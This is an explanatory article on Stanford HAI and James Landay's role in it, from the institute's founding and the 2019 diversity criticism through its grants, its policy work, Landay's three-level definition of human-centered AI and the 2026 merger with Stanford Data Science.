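# James Landay and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI

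## How Stanford HAI was founded and what Landay contributed, 2016 to March 2019

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) is a research, education and policy institute at Stanford University. It opened in March 2019 and draws on faculty from all seven of the university's schools. It gives research grants, runs courses for congressional staff and company executives, and publishes the AI Index, an annual survey of progress in artificial intelligence. James Landay, a professor of computer science, joined the planning around 2017, later ran the institute's research, and has been its director since early 2026. Almost all public information about the founding comes from Stanford or from people who took part in it. Their accounts differ on who deserves credit for the institute and for its name.

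Landay's field is human-computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies and designs how people use computers. For his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, he built SILK, a program that let designers sketch a screen layout on an electronic tablet and then operate the sketch, including its roughly drawn scroll bars and menus. The sketches were left rough so that people would think about the big idea instead of fonts and alignment, according to Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), a profile published after he became co-director. At the University of Washington, where he taught from 2003 to 2013, his group made UbiFit. A pager-sized device with sensors identified its wearer's exercise, and a garden on the phone's screen grew flowers as the exercise added up. In Stanford Engineering's *James Landay*, a podcast interview with the Stanford bioengineer Russ Altman, he explained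 that people glance at their phones a hundred or two hundred times a day, and that a garden could remind them of their goal each time without a chart. The Smart Primer, which he took up seriously after moving to Stanford in 2014, borrows from Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age*, in which a girl's tablet computer teaches her through a story that runs for years. Landay wanted it for children aged about six to twelve who are bored by ordinary school, and he told Altman that he did not want to replace the teacher.

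### From a driveway to a university initiative

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy date the idea for the institute to the summer of 2016. Li is a computer scientist who helped create ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures that did much to start the current era of AI. Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician, was then Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer, and was buying the house behind hers. Their essay *Opening the Gate* (Stanford HAI, 2019), published the day before the launch, describes a talk in Li's driveway. Li had noticed that the people building new technology nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. Philosophers, historians and behavioral scientists had little influence on the work. As provost, Etchemendy had pushed to bring technology into the humanities, and Li wanted him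 to help bring the humanities into technology.

Li then left for Google, where she was chief scientist for AI in the cloud business until September 2018. Much of the planning took place during that period. In 2017 she began talking about the future of AI with Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist and Stanford's new president. To develop the idea further, she recruited Landay and another Stanford computer science professor, Christopher Manning, who works on machine learning and linguistics. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to direct the project with her. Together they brought in Altman, the economist Susan Athey, Surya Ganguli, who works across physics and neurobiology, and the political scientist Rob Reich. The deans of business, engineering, and humanities and sciences encouraged them, and dozens of other professors joined.

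Jonathan Levin, then dean of the business school and now Stanford's president, includes more donors in his account of HAI's founding. In Stanford HAI's *HAI at Age 2* (2021), he recalled that Li came over for tea in the evenings to talk about AI, and that the philanthropist Bob King told him over dinner in Chennai how worried he was about AI's effect on workers. King and Steve Denning, a Stanford trustee, then hosted a series of dinners where faculty and people from industry and government discussed what Stanford might set up. Levin does not mention Landay in this account.

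The university was also running a long-range planning exercise, which it had opened in 2017 by inviting ideas from faculty, students and staff. Stanford HAI was the first initiative to come out of it, according to Adams in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Levin worked on the proposal. During the planning, the organizers offered small seed grants for early-stage research, partly to find out who on campus cared about the subject. They received close to a hundred proposals, more than anyone had expected, and the winners came from all seven schools.

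Li and Etchemendy announced the initiative in October 2018 in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). The trade publication Synced reported in *Fei-Fei Li Named Co-Director of Stanford’s New Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018) that the initiative already had 25 funded projects, including an autism therapy that runs on Google Glass and a project on correcting gender and ethnic bias in algorithms.

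### Who counts as a founder

Landay rarely appears in the documents from those years. Li and Etchemendy did not mention him in the October 2018 announcement. That month Synced named several members of the team, including Manning and Reich but not Landay, though its list ended with "and others". He appears once in the 2019 essay, in the sentence about his recruitment. When the institute opened, Adams listed him as one of six associate directors, with Altman, Athey, Ganguli, Manning and Reich, below the two co-directors.

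By May 2026 Stanford was calling Landay one of the institute's four founders, with Li, Etchemendy and Manning. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), which announced that he would lead the enlarged institute, lists all four. The same list had appeared in March 2024, when Stanford HAI (2024) captioned a fifth-anniversary photograph of the four as the founders and Stanford University (2024) also printed their names. Landay was already a co-director by then, and there is no sign of the list from before he became one, so the dates only partly count against the suspicion that the title came with the job.

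Even so, the 2019 essay and the 2026 announcement are compatible. Li had the idea and took it to Etchemendy first, and no account contradicts that. Li and Etchemendy say that Landay and Manning joined next, to work on a plan. In the essay, this happened before Etchemendy agreed to co-direct, and Altman, Athey, Ganguli and Reich came later. The four founders named in 2026 are therefore the people who were involved, according to the 2019 essay, before the group widened. Landay can fairly be called a founder because he was recruited early to help plan the institute, but it would be an exaggeration to say he was one of the people who first thought of it.

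Little evidence from outside the institute supports Landay's role as a co-founder. The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024) describes him as one, but the student newspaper's article relies largely on an interview with him. *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), published by the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, credits Landay "and his colleagues" with the launch, but it reports on a talk he gave there at the invitation of a longtime collaborator. Neither adds any evidence about 2017. The most useful evidence is still Li and Etchemendy's written account of Landay's recruitment from March 2019, when he was one of six associate directors and they had little to gain from exaggerating his role.

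### The name

According to the 2024 profile by Stanford HAI, Landay "insisted" that the institute's name include "human-centered", a term he took from his own field, which is also called "human-centered computing". The institute published this account of its own co-director more than five years after it was named, and Li and Etchemendy mentioned no such insistence in 2018 or 2019.

The term is familiar in Landay's field. Human-centered design, as he described it to Altman in the interview for Stanford Engineering, means starting with a group of people and finding out what troubles them before choosing any technology. If an engineer had software that could spot skin cancer better than a doctor, Landay would first ask what is going wrong now, such as whether the doctor is making mistakes or taking too long, or whether the patient needs a test to use at home. Designers find the answers by watching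 and interviewing people where they work, which Landay considers more an art than a science. He admitted that university researchers also often start with an invention and look for uses for it. But he said the basic approach had been common knowledge in his field for twenty or thirty years.

Other sources credit the name to other people. Levin told Stanford HAI in 2021 that Li and Etchemendy "settled on the term". In Synced's *Stanford University Launches ‘Human-Centered’ AI Institute* (2019), the reporter Tony Peng credited Li with coining "human-centered AI" in a *New York Times* opinion piece of March 2018. At most, she coined the whole phrase, since designers had used "human-centered" for decades. These accounts are compatible with Landay's. He had probably been part of the planning for some months when Li's article came out, so he could have argued for the word and left the decision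 to the two directors. It is equally possible that Li chose the term on her own. No independent or earlier source settles the question, and the claim that Landay insisted on the name comes only from the 2024 profile.

Levin and Landay also understood "human-centered" differently. Levin took it to mean that all aspects of humanity and society belonged at the center of the discussion about AI, which is an argument for inviting lawyers, economists and philosophers. Landay used it to name a way of designing things. A historian's work on automation would fit Levin's meaning but might have nothing to do with Landay's. After the launch, Landay noticed that people meant different things by the term. He did not try to settle on one meaning at first, but later began writing a definition.

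### The mission and its three principles

The institute opened with the mission "to advance AI research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition". In October 2018 the mission statement had ended with "to benefit humanity", according to Synced, and since the 2026 merger Stanford HAI's *About* page has used a version that also includes data science. It is not known who wrote the original or who changed its ending that winter, and there is no public evidence that Landay drafted it.

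In their essay for Stanford HAI, Li and Etchemendy arranged the mission's three principles so that the first letters of their key words, human, augment and intelligence, spell HAI.

The first is that researchers must study and forecast how AI affects people and guide its development accordingly. Li and Etchemendy wanted scholars in the humanities and social sciences to work out the effects, those in economics and education to soften the bad ones, and those in law, policy and ethics to guide AI's development. An early grant, for example, paid for a study of how self-driving cars would affect society.

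The second principle is that AI should augment what people can do, not replace them. Another early project, a system for improving care in hospital intensive care units, is an example of what they had in mind, since the software helps the doctors and nurses without replacing them. This is the principle closest to Landay's own work. He told Altman that the basic idea of human-centered AI was to help people such as learners, teachers and artists get better at what they do. The resemblance is weak evidence that he wrote the principle, because King and Levin, who were also involved in the planning, were both worried about jobs and had their own reasons to want such a rule.

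The third principle calls for machine intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence", with inspiration from neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science. It is in some tension with the second, since a machine with a person's flexibility is also a better substitute for a person. Li and Etchemendy did not discuss this problem in the essay. At the launch, Etchemendy presented the third principle as a bet on where progress in AI would come from, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). Read that way, it is a forecast about research methods, while the second principle governs what people build with the results.

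All three appeared in the October 2018 announcement, in a different order and slightly different words. If Landay contributed to them, he did so before then.

### The launch, 18 March 2019

More than 900 people came to the opening symposium. The printed program, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Symposium*, lists a session of short talks and a panel for each principle. Bill Gates spoke after lunch, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, closed the day. In the session on intelligence, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that children actively gather the data they need and generalize from very little of it, which AI systems of the time did badly. Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, criticized the algorithms that police forces use. She also asked who the "we" responsible for AI would be, and which communities it would include.

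Landay had no slot in the program, not even in the session on augmenting people, where Michael Bernstein, a younger colleague from Stanford's human-computer interaction group, gave one of the short talks. Not much follows from this. Reich, also an associate director, was not on the program either. (The institute's own report of the event mixed him up with Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary, which is one more reason to treat its in-house history with some care.)

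Much of the institute was already running by that morning. Li and Etchemendy reported roughly 50 projects under way and Adams counted about 55 teams, in either case about double the number in October. About 200 professors had agreed to take part. The institute planned to hire at least 20 more and to share a new 200,000-square-foot building with a data science institute that Stanford was also setting up. Li told the audience that "the creators of AI need to represent humanity". She meant in gender, age, ethnicity and cultural background as well as academic discipline, and critics soon judged the institute's own founding faculty by that standard.

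## Criticism of the founding faculty's diversity, and what followed

When the institute opened, it said publicly that "the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity". The formal mission statement did not include this standard, but Li made the same demand in her speech at the symposium. Within days, several people checked the faculty page on the institute's website against the standard.

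The earliest count, published before the launch, came from a *Mercury News* article quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Unveils New AI Institute* (2019). Of the 78 professors then assigned to the institute, 18 percent were women and about three quarters were white. On 21 March, three days after the symposium, the cybersecurity executive Chad Loder pointed out on Twitter that none of the faculty on the institute's page was Black. The technology site Packt Hub reported that the page listed 121 people. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* gave the same total and reported that more than 100 of them appeared to be white and that most were men. Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’* counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63 percent.

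Gizmodo also reported that the page changed after its reporter wrote to Stanford that Thursday morning. The institute added Juliana Bidadanure, an assistant professor of philosophy, and then her biography. An archived copy showed that she had not been listed before. The timing suggests that the email prompted the change, but Bidadanure had spoken at the institute's opening symposium that Monday, so her absence may have been an oversight that someone fixed in a hurry. Gizmodo did not report how she describes her ethnicity.

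### Why the counts differ

The two best-known figures differ mostly because Quartz counted everyone who looked white, while Gizmodo counted only white men. The reporters also worked from lists of different lengths, and Gizmodo said its figure could apparently change at any moment.

Some of the disagreement remains. If the page simply grew from the 78 people in the *Mercury News* count to the 121 in Quartz's, nearly all 43 newcomers would have to look white for both reports to be right. That is possible, but the reporters more likely sorted some of the same people differently.

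A month after the launch, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) warned in *Discriminating Systems* that classifying people's race or gender by their looks is scientifically flawed and easy to abuse. They themselves cited an informal count by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-founder of the group Black in AI, who said she was one of six Black people among 8,500 at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. They were writing about AI systems, but their warning also applies to reporters judging the faculty page, because nobody can tell from a photograph how a person identifies.

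A rough count is still good evidence of a large imbalance. If Gizmodo had wrongly counted ten people as white men, white men would still have made up more than half of its list. Loder's observation is less secure, because one misjudged or missing person would make it false. People were in fact missing, since about 200 professors had agreed to take part in the institute, and there are no public statistics on the whole group.

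It is harder to say what the numbers should have been. No American faculty would match the world's population. Quartz compared the institute with AI professors in general, fewer than 20 percent of whom were women according to the AI Index, and by that measure 18 percent was ordinary. But the institute's purpose was to look beyond computer science, and its faculty included professors of law, medicine, business and philosophy. Because Stanford could draw on all seven of its schools, a shortage of women in AI cannot fully explain the group's make-up.

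### The critics' case

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the consulting firm Accenture's work on responsible AI, feared that the movement for human-centered AI would erase the women, particularly the women of color, who had built the field. She told Quartz that women did much of the early work in computing because people thought of it as typing, and that they disappeared from the story once there was money and power in it. She saw the same thing happening in AI ethics. Some people had been making the case for human-centered AI five years earlier, she said, when Silicon Valley took no interest, and the movement had suddenly appeared now that the problems were starting to "hit people's pockets".

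Quartz supported her with examples. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had shown that facial recognition is much worse at identifying people of color. Virginia Eubanks had examined the software that a Pennsylvania county used to screen reports of children in danger, and found that families of color were far more likely to face an investigation. In a follow-up, *Tech giants are seeking help on AI ethics*, Quartz went further and wrote that the institute had "excluded" any significant number of people of color from its faculty, including some who had helped create the field.

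"Excluded" was too strong a word for some of the people Quartz had in mind. The institute had assembled its faculty from across Stanford, and Buolamwini was at MIT, Gebru at Google, and Rediet Abebe, the other co-founder of Black in AI, at Cornell, so it could not have listed them without hiring them. It did decide whom to hire next and whom to invite to speak. Its record there was mixed, though Kate Crawford, who had co-founded the AI Now Institute to study AI's effects on society, got a speaking slot at the launch. Chowdhury's complaint does not depend on the faculty list, because a rich new institute can draw attention away from earlier work even if it treats everyone on its own campus fairly.

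Another, more practical argument was that the people who build AI affect which harms anyone notices. The evening before Loder's post, Gizmodo's reporter had attended a sold-out talk in Berkeley by Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*. Noble recalled that in 2010 most people told her algorithms were just math, and that it was hard to find academics for a dissertation committee who would endorse the idea that an algorithm can discriminate.

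West and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument. They held that discrimination in the workforce and bias in the products are two forms of one problem, and that each reinforces the other. One of their examples is an experimental Amazon tool for ranking job applicants, which learned from the company's past hiring to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of all-women's colleges. Engineers tried to make the tool treat such terms neutrally but could not be sure they had succeeded, and Amazon abandoned it. Another example is Amazon's face analysis service, which worked best on light-skinned men and often failed on dark-skinned women. Two women of color exposed this in their research, which Amazon then tried to discredit.

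The face analysis case is more useful for judging a research institute because it better supports the idea that people ask about the failures most likely to affect them. The hiring tool shows how a company's past choices get into its software, but Amazon's own engineers found the fault, and nothing in the account depends on who they were. A few cases like these make it reasonable to expect that a more varied faculty would bring some change in what Stanford studies, but they cannot show how much.

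### The institute's replies

Stanford HAI did not dispute the counts. A spokesperson told Quartz that the institute had "a long way to go", that reaching everyone who could contribute was its top priority, and that the problem would take years to fix. In a statement to Gizmodo on 22 March, the institute agreed that "we're not where we should be", but said it was "extremely proud" of the faculty it had assembled. It offered three pieces of evidence that the faculty's diversity would improve or was better than it looked.

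The institute planned to recruit 20 more professors, with diversity as a priority. Campus Technology's *New Stanford Institute Focuses on Human Benefits of AI* (2019) reported the plan on the day of the launch, so it was not a response to the criticism. The critics could still influence whom the institute hired.

The institute also pointed to AI4ALL, a nonprofit that started at Stanford and introduces students from underrepresented groups to AI. This commitment also predated the criticism. Li and Etchemendy had used their founding essay for Stanford HAI to announce summer research internships for the program's alumni. The remedy is slow, because a high school student in 2019 would need well over a decade to become a professor. West and colleagues doubted that such efforts work by themselves. They argued that decades of attention to the "pipeline" from school to industry had produced no substantial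 progress, partly because workplaces drive people out. Almost half of women who enter technology eventually leave it, more than double the share of men.

Finally, a spokesperson told Quartz that 30 percent of the institute's leadership was female and that a woman had co-founded it. Two of the eight professors who led the institute at its launch, Li and Susan Athey, were women, or 25 percent, so the spokesperson must have counted other people too. The figure was better than the faculty's, but it was irrelevant to Loder's point, which was about race. West and colleagues criticized the industry as a whole for focusing on "women in tech," which they argued tends to favor white women.

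There is no public sign that Landay, then an associate director, answered the critics that March. The essay he published for the launch opened with an office that detects when a worker slouches or tires and adjusts the surroundings to keep that person alert. A doctoral student in Stanford's human-computer interaction group, where Landay teaches, objected that such an office would look very different to people whose employers already watch them closely, such as delivery drivers. The student also argued that an institute founded on AI could hardly be human-centered, because it had chosen its technology first. This objection was especially hard for Landay because he himself holds that design should not start with the technology.

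### Appointments and arguments since 2019

Two more associate directors joined the original six that December, in the first change to the institute's leadership. Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019) introduced Michele Elam, a professor of English who studies how ideas about race and gender change, and Daniel Ho, a law professor whose subjects include antidiscrimination law. Etchemendy praised their backgrounds in the humanities, social science and law. The institute did not connect the appointments with the events of March, and it may already have been planning them. Elam's role did address part of the criticism, because she was to expand the institute's work with the humanities and arts, particularly on equity.

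Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) describes some of that work. With Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity, the institute started a graduate fellowship in technology and racial equity and hosted practitioners from outside the university. One of them, the machine learning specialist Jazmia Henry, built an open collection of more than 141,000 words of African American Vernacular English so that developers could make language software less biased against its speakers. Elam helped choose the institute's junior faculty fellows. Three people held or had accepted that post by the time of the report, and it is unclear whether the institute ever made all 20 hires it had promised. More than 30 high school students attended its AI4ALL summer program in 2022.

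In August 2021, Meredith Whittaker, Crawford's co-founder at AI Now, repeated Chowdhury's charge of erasure. The institute had just opened a center to study what it called "foundation models", large AI systems that developers can adapt to many uses. Most were language models, and Google had fired Gebru the previous December after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of such models. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Whittaker called the new name "an attempt at erasure" because anyone who searched for it would miss that history. Percy Liang, the center's director, replied that a foundation is unfinished and supports many things, and that these foundations were shaky.

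Liang's side had a plain reason for a new term, since some of the models work with images as well as text. Tech Brew had to correct its article on this point. Whatever the motive, Whittaker's prediction about search results could still have come true. The institute still covered Gebru's views afterwards. In May 2022 it published *Timnit Gebru* (2022), a report on her argument that ethical AI requires institutional and structural change.

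Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru until Google fired her too, agreed to speak at the 2021 workshop. By one attendee's account, she scrolled through the institute's list of people and remarked on how alike the founding faculty had been. She did not think anyone had intended this, but said that an institution that makes no deliberate effort tells some people they are less welcome. She thought the workshop was more inclusive. The same attendee wrote that Landay reported progress with incoming faculty and more funding for diverse candidates, the closest he has come to a public answer. Mitchell made a similar complaint about AI as a whole in an interview with TIME, saying its culture "disproportionately excludes women and people of color".

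The leadership has changed several times since. In November 2023, Elam, Ho and Reich moved from associate director to senior fellow, and Stanford HAI (2023) named three successors: Julian Nyarko from the law school, Ge Wang from music and Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence and national security. Six more senior fellows joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 22. Landay, by then a co-director, told Stanford HAI (2025) that the group covered technical AI, AI safety, economics, human-centered design and AI's effects on society. By November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* listed twelve faculty associate directors, twice as many as at the launch. They again included Ho and Reich. Elam was still a senior fellow and had taken a university post overseeing AI in undergraduate education.

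These announcements describe the newcomers by field. The roster lists names and titles but not gender or race, and the counts from March 2019 still seem to be the only public figures on the faculty's make-up, so it is impossible to say whether the institute has come closer to the standard it set. In 2026 Landay told Stanford HAI that the institute had brought in people from all seven schools "to represent the different societal viewpoints". Li's standard at the launch included that range of disciplines, but also a range of genders, ages and ethnicities.

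## Landay's leadership, from research head to director, 2019 to 2026

Landay began as one of the institute's six associate directors, and seven years later he ran it alone. Stanford has published little about his promotions in between, so their dates come mostly from the titles on his slides and the institute's web pages.

Landay was in charge of research by the institute's fall conference in November 2022. Stanford HAI called him its vice director in a report on the event, and The Stanford Daily called him faculty director of research. The slides for his lecture on 6 December 2023, *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (Landay, 2023), still listed him as "Vice Director". His slides for a talk of the same name on 13 February 2024 (Landay, 2024) listed him as "Co-Director", so he was promoted in the ten weeks between.

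Landay probably became acting co-director to cover for Li. Stanford HAI's undated list, *Leadership*, gives him that title and notes that Li was on leave from her professorship. The institute soon dropped "acting", calling him "newly appointed co-director" in August 2024, and its 2024–25 annual report lists Li, Etchemendy and Landay as co-directors.

Stanford HAI moved to a single director in early 2026. Landay is co-director in a news item dated 23 January and director in one dated 2 April, both on his HAI profile page. There seems to be no public announcement with an exact date or a reason. The most likely explanation is the coming merger with Stanford Data Science, then headed by the economist Guido Imbens, because Landay was already leading the transition with Imbens and Li.

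### What the grants pay for

As head of research, Landay oversaw the institute's grants, which fall into three areas based on its founding principles: "human impact", "augment human capabilities" and "intelligence".

The institute had given more than $40 million to over 300 Stanford scholars by August 2024, and its total had reached $60 million by May 2026. The $10.4 million it gave for 2023–24 appears to include $1.8 million in cloud computing credits from Microsoft and Google.

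Researchers with early ideas can apply for one-year seed grants of up to $75,000. In January 2025 Stanford HAI (2025) awarded $2.37 million to 32 teams, an average close to the maximum. The institute hopes that other funders will support the projects that succeed. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), about $12 million in seed grants had attracted more than $25 million in outside funding, though some of those researchers would surely have raised money anyway. Dora Demszky, a professor of education data science, used a seed grant to help build Coteach.ai, which writes warm-ups and practice questions for standard middle-school math lessons. The Gates Foundation later gave the project $400,000.

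Hoffman-Yee grants are much larger and go to teams from several disciplines. A winning team gets up to $500,000 for the first year, then competes for up to $2 million more over the next two years. To compete, it presents its work at a public symposium and answers questions in a private interview.

One of these teams tried to change how social media platforms decide which posts to show. Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who had spoken at the institute's launch, led it with colleagues from communication, psychology, law and engineering. In August 2022 it was among the six teams that shared $2.75 million from Stanford HAI (2022). The researchers used social science research on anti-democratic attitudes to design an algorithm that could measure those attitudes in posts, and built a news feed that showed people fewer posts expressing them. In an online experiment with nearly 2,000 American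 partisans, the feed reduced political animosity. People engaged with it as much as before and did not see it as a threat to free speech. Stanford HAI's *Four Research Teams Awarded New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding* (2023) lists the project among four that won up to $2 million each, and a paper followed in April 2024. The institute does not report that any platform has adopted the algorithm.

In the most recent round, in November 2026, seven teams won a total of $3.5 million for work in medicine, science, law and education, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*.

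The institute also has permanent centers, but Landay doesn't lead the best known of them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson runs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which opened in 2020 and studies AI's effects on work, partly through records from the payroll company ADP. Percy Liang's center for foundation models tests AI systems built by others and publishes the results, including safety tests of 78 language models in 2024–25. It also publishes an index of how much the leading developers disclose about their models. The Stanford Center for AI Safety develops techniques for building AI systems that people have good reason to trust. Landay helped start a smaller lab that studies whether sensors can help older people stay in their homes longer without invading their privacy.

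### Policy work in Washington

In his 2024 interview with The Stanford Daily, Landay singled out the institute's training for congressional staff and its campaign for a national AI research resource.

The institute started the training, a three-day "boot camp" at Stanford, in August 2022. More than 75 staff members from both parties attended in the first three years, and another 25 came in 2025. They hear from researchers about AI's effects on areas such as work, health care and international security. Attendance shows demand for the program but doesn't measure its influence on legislation.

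The research resource would give academics, nonprofit researchers and start-ups access to computing power and government data they could not otherwise afford. The institute proposed the resource in March 2019, published a blueprint in 2021, and says it "envisioned and championed" the CREATE AI Act, the bill that would establish it. Landay told The Stanford Daily that the institute was a driving force behind the bill. The newspaper also listed "the passage" of the bill among the institute's successes, but Congress had not passed it. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it never got past the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk. The Stanford Daily article does not quote Landay on the bill's passage, so the mistake may be the reporter's.

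Supporters reintroduced the bill in the House in March 2025, and the committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). Four senators from both parties reintroduced the Senate version in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by the end of its term, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

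The campaign has still had some practical result. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation began a two-year pilot of the resource, which Axios described as offering researchers computing power, data, software and training. The institute had proposed the idea almost five years earlier, so its claim to have been an early advocate is sound. It is harder to tell how much the institute influenced the government's decision.

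### Human-centered AI at three levels

Landay's most personal project as research head was to define human-centered AI. He had presented his definition in talks since at least the 2022 conference, usually under the title "AI for Good Isn't Good Enough". He thinks it is too easy to choose a worthy cause, or to point out the harm AI might do, without changing how anyone builds it.

Bay Area Science's abstract of the talk, *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough*, describes three levels of design. At the user level, designers study the needs and abilities of the people who operate a system, then test and improve successive versions with them. At the community level, they give the people affected by the system an early role in the design. At the level of society, they forecast the wider consequences and try to address them throughout the project. Self-driving cars were one of Landay's examples in 2022.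 The passenger is the user, but the way the car brakes also affects pedestrians, and its effect on traffic matters to the whole city.

The institute's 2024 profile of Landay gives two examples of work that fails his test. In one, an AI researcher chooses health as a topic but does not consider how the work will affect doctors, patients and society. If that researcher trained a program to read scans more accurately, for instance, passing Landay's test would also mean learning whether doctors have time to check its answers, involving patients in the design, and thinking about what happens if only rich hospitals can buy it.

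In the other example, a sociologist studies how an algorithm affects workers, but only after an employer has begun to use it. The sociologist pays attention to people, but too late to influence the design. That is a harsh standard for social science, because no one can foresee some effects, and a later study may be the only way to find them. It would also rule out some of the institute's own research. The Digital Economy Lab's payroll records, for instance, can only show the effects of AI that employers already use. The definition therefore makes more sense as a standard for building systems than for all research about AI. In its 2026 merger announcement, Stanford HAI said researchers should weigh these effects through deployment and maintenance, which eases the problem somewhat. A study of workers could then count if the designers used its findings to fix the system.

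The definition does not cover what to do when people disagree. A manager may want scheduling software that fills every shift at the lowest cost, while the staff want predictable hours. Consulting both sides will reveal the conflict, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

### The paper behind the definition

The 2024 profile mentioned an "upcoming paper" on the definition, but no separate paper seems to have appeared. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) cites Landay's definition in the same words as the abstract of an online talk he gave that January, CAIML's *AI For Good Isn't Good Enough* (2023). The paper places it among several competing definitions. Xu's 2019 definition, one of these, requires technology that fully reflects human intelligence. That requirement is close to the institute's third principle, but Landay's three levels include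 nothing similar.

The nearest substitute for the missing paper is *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the systems behind chatbots. Landay is one of nearly 60 authors, so it is hard to say which ideas are his. The survey argues that developers should consider people at every stage, from collecting data to releasing the model, instead of making corrections near the end. These people include workers who label data and those whose writing is included in the data without their knowledge.

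One of their examples is close to Landay's health case. If a doctor uses a language model to write clinical notes, the patient never uses the software but is still affected by its mistakes. Relatives, insurers and hospital administrators may be affected too. Ziems and colleagues admit there is no formula for choosing whose interests come first. They advise designers to ask who is most likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design, and to involve the most important groups from the beginning.

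Landay and four of his co-authors then wrote a short version for the institute's corporate members, *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 July 2026. They tell companies to test models in real work instead of relying on benchmark scores, and to decide when the software should defer to a person. They also warn about harms that build up slowly, such as workers losing skills or users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Much of their case is commercial, and they promise that human-centered AI "offers a competitive advantage".

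This version is less demanding of companies than Landay's definition. Zhao and colleagues tell companies to count frontline workers and affected communities as stakeholders, but they want teams of specialists in areas such as product design, law and risk to be in charge. They do praise Masakhane, a network of researchers who build tools for African languages, as a way for communities to shape the technology themselves. But a company could follow most of their advice without involving the people affected in the design.

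### Whether grants depend on the definition

Stanford HAI now asks grant applicants in what ways, "if any", their approach relates to its framework for human-centered research, which is presumably based on Landay's work. The question appears in both *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants*. In the first, the institute said it was still "working to develop" the framework, and in the second, it said it had done so.

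Neither lists the framework among the criteria for choosing winners. Reviewers of seed proposals consider likely benefit, originality, team quality and fit with the three research areas, among other things. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* lists criteria about boldness, collaboration between disciplines and training future leaders. Reviewers may give some weight to a good answer about the framework, but under the published rules an applicant could say that the framework does not apply and still win.

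This makes sense because seed grants can pay for a historian's book or a series of lectures, and the "intelligence" area includes basic work on how machines learn. One Hoffman-Yee team was designing a computer chip inspired by the brain. Requiring user testing or community workshops for all of these would be strange, and a strict rule would probably lead applicants to write a lot of insincere paragraphs.

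The ethics and society review comes closer to enforcing Landay's ideas. Since a pilot in 2021, applicants have had to write a one-page statement describing the ethical and social problems their project might cause, and a panel can ask for more before the institute releases any money. In a survey of researchers who had gone through the review, 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to do it again. The review makes researchers think about society early, as Landay wants, but it does not require them to let anyone outside the team take part.

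### The merger of May 2026

In October 2025 Landay, Li, Etchemendy and Manning published an essay calling on universities to carry on open AI research as company labs became more secretive. In December they joined other Stanford scholars in asking the federal government to support "team science", meaning research by large groups with professional staff. Both ideas became part of the plan for a larger institute.

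On 4 May 2026 Stanford announced that Stanford Data Science would merge into Stanford HAI, with Landay as director. Stanford HAI contributed its network of more than 400 scholars, its grant programs and its ties to industry. Stanford Data Science brought its Marlowe computing cluster, fellowships for young researchers, and centers in fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience and sustainability. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay said that problems such as improving health care require large datasets and the means to run AI on them. He added that the time left to shape AI for the public good had become "much, much shorter" than the founders expected.

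The same interview gives the institute a new mission, to use AI and data science to benefit humanity by making discoveries, inventing technology, changing education and having a "societal impact". Discovery is the main addition to the 2019 mission. The new wording no longer mentions policy, though Landay still counts research on jobs, companies and design methods as work on societal impact.

For discovery, Landay wants teams of 20 to 30 people instead of the usual laboratory of about five. They would include professors, students, research engineers, data scientists, designers and program managers. The institute's existing grants could not pay for these teams by themselves. Even the largest Hoffman-Yee award, $2.5 million over three years, comes to between $28,000 and $42,000 a year for each member. Some members would already have Stanford salaries, but the engineers and managers would need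 other funding.

Landay has also made openness the institute's defining commitment. He wants it to share its research, code, data, models and courses, because nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without knowing what is in it. This distinguishes the institute from the leading AI companies, and Liang's center already has a project to build fully open models. Data will be the hard part to share. Landay justified the merger partly by the need to work with "large, often sensitive datasets", and a hospital cannot simply put its patient records online. He has not explained publicly what the limits on sharing would be.

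He also said that "for humanity" cannot mean only North America or the West, and that the institute had begun working with universities in Asia, the Middle East and Europe.

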